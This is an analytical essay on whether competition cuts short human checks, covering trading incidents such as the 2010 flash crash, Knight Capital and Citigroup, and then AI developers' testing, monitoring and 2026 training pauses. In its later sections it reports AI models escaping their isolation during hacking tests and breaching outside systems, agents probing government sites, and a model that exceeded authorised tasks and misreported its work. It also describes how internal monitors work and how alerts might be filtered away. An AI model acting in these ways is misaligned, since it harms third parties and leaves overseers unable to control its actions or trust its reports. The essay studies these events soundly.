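Trading firms post offers to buy and sell shares, and news can make an offer out of date. Suppose a firm offers to sell a share for £10.00, and a price change in a related market makes it worth £10.01. The firm will try to cancel the offer while its rivals try to buy at the old price. They have all seen the same public information, so the firm whose message reaches the exchange first wins. Economists call the profit from such races latency arbitrage.

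Ordinary exchange records leave out failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel, so researchers can only infer from them when traders were racing. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange from 43 days in 2015, which included the failed attempts. They counted a race when at least two participants went for the same share at the same price at almost the same moment, and some succeeded while others failed. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) found trades microseconds apart in public data from the Chicago exchange CME, but those data cannot show whether traders were racing or the exchange's own systems had bunched the orders together.

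Shares in the 100 largest British companies each had about 537 races per day, roughly one a minute, and the races made up 22% of trading volume. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a light, at least 20,000 times as long.

The average race was worth about £2. Even if orders could wait, checking each one would not be worth the money, because a minute of a reviewer's time at £120 an hour would cost about as much.

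Other investors pay for the races because firms that expect faster rivals to accept their outdated offers protect themselves by charging more to trade. Aquilina and colleagues put the cost at about 53p on a £10,000 trade outside the races, and estimate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading immediately by 17%. They estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm has to pay for speed because the others do.

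These figures are strong evidence that firms will pay heavily to be slightly faster when the first to act gets the profit, but much weaker evidence that anyone lost a useful check. Electronic trading has lowered the cost of trading overall, and an error in a single race costs a few pounds. The serious danger is that a program repeats an error thousands of times before anyone notices.

### Checks set in advance

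Nobody can check each order, so people instead set limits beforehand on how large an order may be, how far its price may differ from the market's and how much money the firm may put at risk. Software then applies these limits to every order. This is Drexler's combination of slow planning and fast execution.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted its market access rule in November 2010. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains that the rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders exceeding pre-set financial limits, as well as orders that look like duplicates or have an implausible price or size. Each broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

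Such a limit can stop an order that is too large, but it doesn't test whether the order was a good idea. It also has to stop trading automatically, because an alert would have to wait for a person to act.

### The flash crash of 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. It used a program designed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes this account from the SEC and the futures regulator.

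Fast traders bought many of the contracts, then started selling, partly to each other. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the extra volume made the program sell faster. A program set to sell 9% of volume would sell 900 contracts a minute when 10,000 are trading and 7,200 when 80,000 are, even if the same contracts are changing hands repeatedly. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day.

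The futures fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. At 2:45:28, an automatic control at the exchange paused trading in them for five seconds. Prices then stabilised, and the futures rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that the Dow Jones index of leading shares fell by nearly 1,000 points but ended the day down 348.

The main failure was that the company let the program sell without a check. A sale of this size would normally have taken up to five hours, and the company could have set a minimum price or had people release the orders gradually. Thirteen minutes was also long enough for someone watching the price to stop the program. Markets were already volatile that afternoon, so waiting may have seemed risky, but the company was not about to lose its place to a rival. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that fast traders did not cause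 the crash but made it worse by trading ahead of slower ones. Competition therefore added to the damage, but it does not explain why the program had no price limit.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million because of a software error on 1 August 2012. Its staff had installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that morning, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held code Knight had stopped using in 2003. When customers' orders reached it, the old code kept buying and selling without registering that it had already filled them. It turned 212 small orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes.

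Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error in the hour and a half before the market opened. The emails were not designed as alerts, staff did not usually read them, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. At the average pace at which these built up, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

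Technicians looked for the fault while the trading continued. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began to malfunction too.

By then the staff lacked time, since each minute cost about $10 million. But they had been installing the code since 27 July, and the SEC found that a simple double-check could have prevented the loss. Knight had no written procedure that required one. The start date was a deadline, but the SEC did not find that it caused the missing review.

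The case also shows the limits of liability as a remedy. Knight bore the loss itself and could have avoided it with very little work, so the model of a rational person who skips a check because it takes too much work does not fit. The firm had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a desk mistakenly traded on test data, and had corrected only that problem. It later paid $12 million to settle the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the market access rule.

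### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reports that the trader typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the box for dollars, creating a sale of $444 billion. The trader checked the total, but in a field that relied on a missing price feed and showed minus 58 million, which looked like the expected number.

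A window then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The system let traders override most of them with one click, which the trader did. A final window showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Value of the sale |
|---|---|
| What the trader intended | $58 million |
| What the trader entered | $444 billion |
| After blocks that traders could not override | $196 billion |
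| After further automatic blocks | $189 billion |
| Still free to trade after automatic suspensions | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

A deadline does not explain this, because the trader had chosen a program that would spread the sale over the rest of the day, and another minute of checking would have done little harm. Reading all 711 warnings at three seconds each would take about 36 minutes, but reading the total in the final window takes only a moment.

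People had probably learned to dismiss the warnings. After a smaller error in 2020, a trader on the same desk said the warning window appeared frequently, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisor of banks. Internal auditors also found in 2020 that nobody monitored whether overrides of such warnings in the system were appropriate. This does not establish what the trader in 2022 was thinking, but people learn to click through a warning that appears often and is easy to override.

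Citigroup's London desk also lacked an automatic check that its New York desk had used since 2013. The check blocked any basket of shares worth more than a set limit, which was $4 billion in 2022. The same limit in London would have stopped the whole sale, and Citigroup added it there 11 days after the error.

The staff who monitored such orders did not stop it either. One monitoring desk was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts. It was busy answering clients' questions about why the market was falling. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The trader found the mistake after 11 minutes, when a separate risk system showed that the bank had sold far more than it should have. A European share index had fallen just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total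 of £61.6 million.

Limits set in advance can also go out of date, so a firm that uses them instead of reviewing orders still needs someone to review the limits. One Citigroup control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved 5%. Staff raised this to 15% in March 2020 because the pandemic had made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the error. In another Citigroup system, traders changed a size limit about 985 times in just over a year without the required approval, and 31 of those changes raised it.

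### Halts, speed bumps and batch auctions

Exchanges can give people time by pausing trading. After the flash crash, the SEC and the main American exchanges began a trial that paused trading in any S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. About 30 of these shares had fallen that far that fast on 6 May, according to *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 'flash crash'* (Gordon, 2010). Five minutes is too short to analyse a company, but it may be enough to look for news or cancel a faulty order. Citigroup's trader needed several attempts and about three and a half minutes to cancel the sale after seeing that something was wrong.

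The five-second pause during the crash gave people almost no time to think. It may have worked because it interrupted traders' race to get out of the market. Kirilenko and colleagues favour short pauses followed by an auction, so that traders return to the market together.

The evidence from that day suggests that the pause may have helped. While the paused futures recovered, some individual securities kept falling, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels. But this was only one pause, and the futures might have recovered without it. Halts could also do harm if traders who see one coming rush to sell before it starts.

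Speed bumps and batch auctions are meant to make small speed advantages matter less. A speed bump delays orders by a tiny, fixed amount. If it delays only orders that accept an existing offer, the firm that posted the offer has time to withdraw it. A batch auction collects orders for a short period and then executes them together at one price. With an auction every tenth of a second, being 10 microseconds faster helps only if news arrives in the last 10 microseconds before the auction, or about one time in 10,000. *Liquid Speed* (2019) cites Budish, Cramton and Shim's argument that firms would then compete on price instead of speed.

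Neither design gives a person time to review an order, since even a tenth of a second is too short. But both remove much of the reward for speed, which helps if the aim is to keep firms from giving up slower, more careful software. The 17% saving is an estimate from the London data, not a result from an exchange that made the change.

Exchanges have reasons to keep the race going. Fast traders pay them for quick data feeds and for space close to the exchange's computers, which would be worth less if the race ended. An exchange that slowed trading on its own might also lose those traders to a competitor. Aquilina and colleagues note that the firms that profit from the races have a strong incentive to preserve them. Some exchanges have proposed speed bumps, but *Liquid Speed* cites a warning by Brolley and Cimon that an exchange may choose the most profitable design even if it doesn't end the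 race. A rule for all exchanges would remove the fear of losing business to a competitor, but regulators have not agreed on one.

### Investment decisions that can wait

None of these three incidents involved an AI adviser, and all of them concern how firms carried out trades. Deciding what to buy is usually slower. A fund manager who reads an AI system's analysis of a company often has hours or days to check it against the company's accounts.

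Waiting to check AI advice is costly when the advice contains information that other investors will soon discover. Price movements alone don't make waiting costly, since an unpredictable price is about as likely to fall as to rise. Suppose an AI system recommends a purchase that will gain £20,000 if the analysis is right and lose £100,000 if it is wrong. The analysis is wrong 10% of the time, and a 15-minute check catches 80% of the errors.

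| How fast rivals use up the gain | Expected profit without a check | Expected profit with a check |
|---|---|---|
| Half of what remains every hour | £8,000 | about £13,100 |
| Half of what remains every 5 minutes | £8,000 | £250 |

The manager should check the advice in the first case but not in the second, although it is equally reliable in both. If many funds buy the same AI system, they may all get the same recommendation at once, which would move managers from the first case towards the second. They would also all make the same mistake when the advice is wrong.

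Order limits offer little protection here, because a purchase of ordinary size in the wrong company passes all of them. The rules on automated trading may also not apply. The FCA's notice defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer sets details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with limited or no human intervention. A manager who studies a recommendation and then places the order falls outside that definition. It is less clear whether the definition covers a manager who approves a hundred recommendations an hour with a click.

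Funds are unusually well placed to find out whether checking AI advice is worth the delay. They can record the price when the advice arrives and again when the check ends, for both the recommendations they follow and those they reject. After a few hundred decisions, they could compare the money lost to delay with the losses that checking prevented.

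## AI developers: testing and review during a race

Fund managers can compare each recommendation with what the market did next. Most people who use AI advice have no such record, so they rely partly on the developer's pre-release tests. While a developer runs those tests, its competitors keep building their own models. But no outside event sets the release date, and a developer that wants another month of testing can usually take it. The behaviour of AI developers is therefore a fairly direct test of whether competition cuts checks short.

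### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its models from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. Some OpenAI researchers also said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as biological weapons.

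City AM links the shorter tests to OpenAI's race with Google, Meta and xAI, but the timing alone does not show that the race caused the cuts. When a reporter asked about the cuts, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to a new version of the company's safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says there that new training methods let it release better models more often, so it needs tests that can keep up.

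The framework uses automated tests and slower "deep dives". Every model it covers goes through the automated tests, each with a warning score that staff set in advance. Deep dives may include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies and outside evaluations. An internal committee reads the automated results, and if they stay below the warning scores, it can recommend taking no further action.

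Automated testing can be as safe as months of testing if it rarely misses what a deep dive would find, and OpenAI plans periodic deep dives to confirm that. More frequent releases still bring more misses. Suppose one model in 20 is dangerous and the automated tests miss one dangerous model in ten. A company would then let a dangerous model through about once a century if it released two models a year, and about once a decade if it released 20. Customers might not catch it either, especially if they are in a hurry to adopt new models, as the Pentagon is with its 30-day rule.

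OpenAI's explanation doesn't rule out competition, since a company may release models more often because its rivals do. Developers could make the cause much clearer by publishing how many days of testing they planned for each model, how many they used and why they stopped. If testing often ended early just after a rival's release, competition would be the most likely reason.

### When a rival goes first

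The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another company develops or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim. These rules date from April 2025, but in May OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

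The clause applies only once OpenAI has rigorously confirmed what the rival did. This restriction is useful because the scientists who raced to publish protein structures seem to have hurried partly because they expected rivals who never appeared.

If two developers both promised to stay more protective than the other, neither could undercut the other. But if a third company without such a promise released a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, each of the two could lower its own safeguards to just above that level, as long as it judged the added risk to be small.

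That judgement could go wrong even if every company makes it honestly. Suppose a rival's model creates a 2% yearly chance of catastrophe, and OpenAI's model would add 0.2 percentage points with weaker safeguards. OpenAI might reasonably consider the increase too small to matter. If ten developers reasoned the same way and each added that much, the total risk would roughly double.

In ordinary decisions about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI's committee also considers the risk that other companies' models already create. The framework does not apply the three conditions to these decisions.

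Anthropic changed its rules more openly in early 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time. The third version dropped that commitment. According to Firstpost, the company said the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that Anthropic no longer has to pause if it believes it does not lead its competitors.

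PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the main argument of Anthropic's policy. If one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies could no longer do useful safety work. This argument holds if the others would carry on regardless. But a company that pauses only when it leads may never pause in a close race, because two companies a few weeks apart can each believe that the other is ahead. Race models also predict that developers are least cautious when the race is close.

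Anthropic's explanation is direct evidence that competition can make a company withdraw a promise, but weaker evidence that the company then checked less. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change by someone who had pushed for it, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Anthropic had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The old promise was therefore less firm than many people had believed.

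Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, took effect on 8 July. Its main sections cover risk reports, outside review and a roadmap of safety goals, and an appendix is called "Commitments Related to Competitors". A company that sets its own goals may choose easy ones. In April, Anthropic reported that it had achieved two of its goals, one of which was to launch some research projects.

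### Checking the work of AI agents

Developers also have to check the work that AI agents do inside the company, such as writing code and running experiments. A change to a program can usually wait a day, so the difficulty is decision tempo, the rate at which changes arrive for review. For example, if ten engineers each write five changes a week and each review takes 30 minutes, the team spends 25 hours a week on review. If agents raise the output to 20 changes per engineer, reviewing them all as thoroughly takes 100 hours. A team that still sets aside 25 hours has seven and a half minutes per change. That is enough to read the description and see that the automated tests passed, but often too little to understand what the code does, so the reviews turn into rubber-stamping.

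Agents that ask permission before they act create another review queue. If a person answers 100 requests a day and one in 2,000 is harmful, a harmful one arrives about once every 20 working days. Someone who approves every request unread will be right 99.95% of the time, so a company would have to plant harmful requests to find out whether its reviewers were reading requests before approving them.

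Automated review can reduce the number of cases that reach people. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that the company expanded in August. Detectors examine a model's internal activity at every word or word fragment it produces. They pass possible problems to slower automated investigators, which check the whole sequence of actions for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards.

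OpenAI aims to alert people within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. They therefore stop when in doubt, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado fired when it got no reply. This rule is much easier for a training company to adopt than for an air-defence crew, because pausing delays the company's work and costs it money but endangers nobody.

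OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. This shortens the delay after someone decides to stop a job, but an agent could still do a lot of damage in the hour before that decision.

The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A developer that monitored everything could therefore do about 17% less work than a rival that had the same computing power and monitored nothing. However, a developer can add computing power for monitoring as its work grows, whereas it cannot quickly quadruple its number of experienced reviewers.

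People still have to deal with the alerts. If agents do four times as much work, staff will get about four times as many alerts unless the detectors improve. An overloaded team could make the detectors less sensitive, which would shorten the queue without anyone visibly skipping a check. Software used by Citigroup's monitoring team filtered out nearly all alerts about suspended shares. A developer could plant violations to find out whether its detectors miss too much and whether people respond properly to the alerts that remain.

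### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in ways that seem to count against the claim that competition prevents checking.

| Date | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI slows development of its Astra model | It cannot rule out that Astra has critical cyberattack abilities |
| Reported 18 August | OpenAI says it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks | A break-in by its own models, and the concern about Astra |
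| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short in safety tests |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces that it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment, without an incident |

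The first decision followed a written rule. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. At the critical level for cyberattacks, the framework requires a halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Written rules can therefore make a developer wait even when stopping puts it at a disadvantage. But OpenAI decides which safeguards are adequate, so it also decides when the wait ends. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level and described stronger safeguards for its release. Astra was available to customers by 11 September.

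The break-in happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) also links the pause to a model's escape.

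OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

The September pause also followed unexpected behaviour. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that it was the company's second in three months.

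These two pauses show that competition does not always prevent a developer from stopping after an incident. They are weaker evidence of what OpenAI would have done without an incident. An incident suggests that errors are more common or more serious than the company thought, which makes further checking more worthwhile even if the delay is as harmful to the company as before. It also makes carrying on riskier, because a second break-in could bring lawsuits, new laws or the loss of staff. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, mentions resignations and public warnings from former researchers before the September pause.

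The same article reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company in that position may lose less by pausing training if it can use the freed chips to serve customers. It is unclear whether OpenAI did this.

GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence about pre-release testing, because the results led OpenAI to reject a finished model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the tasks that users had authorised and one of whether it reported what it had done. OpenAI had expected to put the model into ChatGPT and its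 coding product, Codex, the following month.

Rejecting the model probably did OpenAI little commercial harm, since it could keep selling the earlier Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Customers also dislike an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to reject the model. A model that pleased its users but made attacks on other people easier would be a harder test of the company's willingness to delay a release.

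Anthropic's delay is the best evidence that a developer can wait without an incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei's explanation that Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of learning from large amounts of data, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of the files that contain it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, a six-week delay uses up almost half of it.

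Anthropic delayed training in the same year that it dropped its commitment to pause, so a company's written promises are an unreliable guide to its behaviour. But conditions in November were unusual because OpenAI had paused twice and shelved a model, which gave Anthropic less reason to fear that its main rival would rush ahead. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that Amodei had already called for a slowdown in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents the company's voluntary steps as a demonstration of the legislation he wants. The delay may therefore bring political benefits that partly offset its disadvantages.

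Companies announce their pauses but have little reason to announce the tests they skipped, so these cases cannot show how often developers wait. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this puts it at a disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it little choice in ways that are not obvious.

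### How much time the delays buy

AI Futures Project modelled the effect of Anthropic's decisions. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the January run can use what researchers learn before it starts. The delay does give Anthropic six more weeks to prepare for that one run, which was its purpose.

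Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. This could matter more, because it slows every round of using one model to help build the next.

| Waiting period before a new model can help build better ones | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
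| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the wait applies throughout AI's takeover of AI research. Amodei proposes making the longer wait a legal requirement, which would also keep a careful company from losing ground to American rivals that would otherwise skip it.

### Could developers agree to wait?

OpenAI wants common rules too. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, calls for mandatory national safety requirements and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Lehane also wants OpenAI to work with other developers on voluntary standards without waiting for governments. Siddiqui reports that at a staff meeting in September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals.

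*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which the company argues that a developer holding back alone can lose ground. OpenAI says its own pause hurt its competitive position. The news agencies accepted an embargo out of the same concern about holding back alone.

An agreement works only if its members can see whether the others keep it. Developers can see a rival's releases but not its training runs. OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. It proposes using such scores with other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. At each threshold, the developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would be on how well people can monitor the model, but OpenAI has not said where the threshold should be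 or how a developer would pass. Rivals would have good reason to dispute scores that a company calculated itself.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the same access as employees, could make an agreement easier to enforce. They could see whether the company had cut a test short, which its rivals and customers usually cannot. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei wants the law to require them at every leading developer. He would also let the government block any training or release that posed an unacceptable risk.

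OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any major reinforcement learning run. At present, a run usually continues unless someone inside the company finds a reason to stop it. Under this rule, the company would need evidence to continue, so a missing or unfinished check would delay the run. Staff under pressure may produce the document as a formality, so someone outside the team should be able to reject it.

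Competition may sometimes encourage checks. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and those companies then become interested in it. Potential employees may learn more than customers do about how a developer works, so they plausibly reward careful testing. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may name such practices partly to please Anthropic. But OpenAI's 2025 framework provides some independent evidence of imitation. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing which risks to track.

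American developers who reached an agreement would still face competitors abroad. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. American companies could spend at most that long on additional checks before losing their lead, unless China also slowed down or fell behind for other reasons. Several months would be a great improvement on the few days of testing reported in 2025.

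Whether the American lead would give developers enough time for checks depends on what the checks have to establish. Amodei believes developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. He favours cooperation with China on safety but regards a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. If he is right, the American lead is far too short, and developers would probably need an international agreement to get that time.
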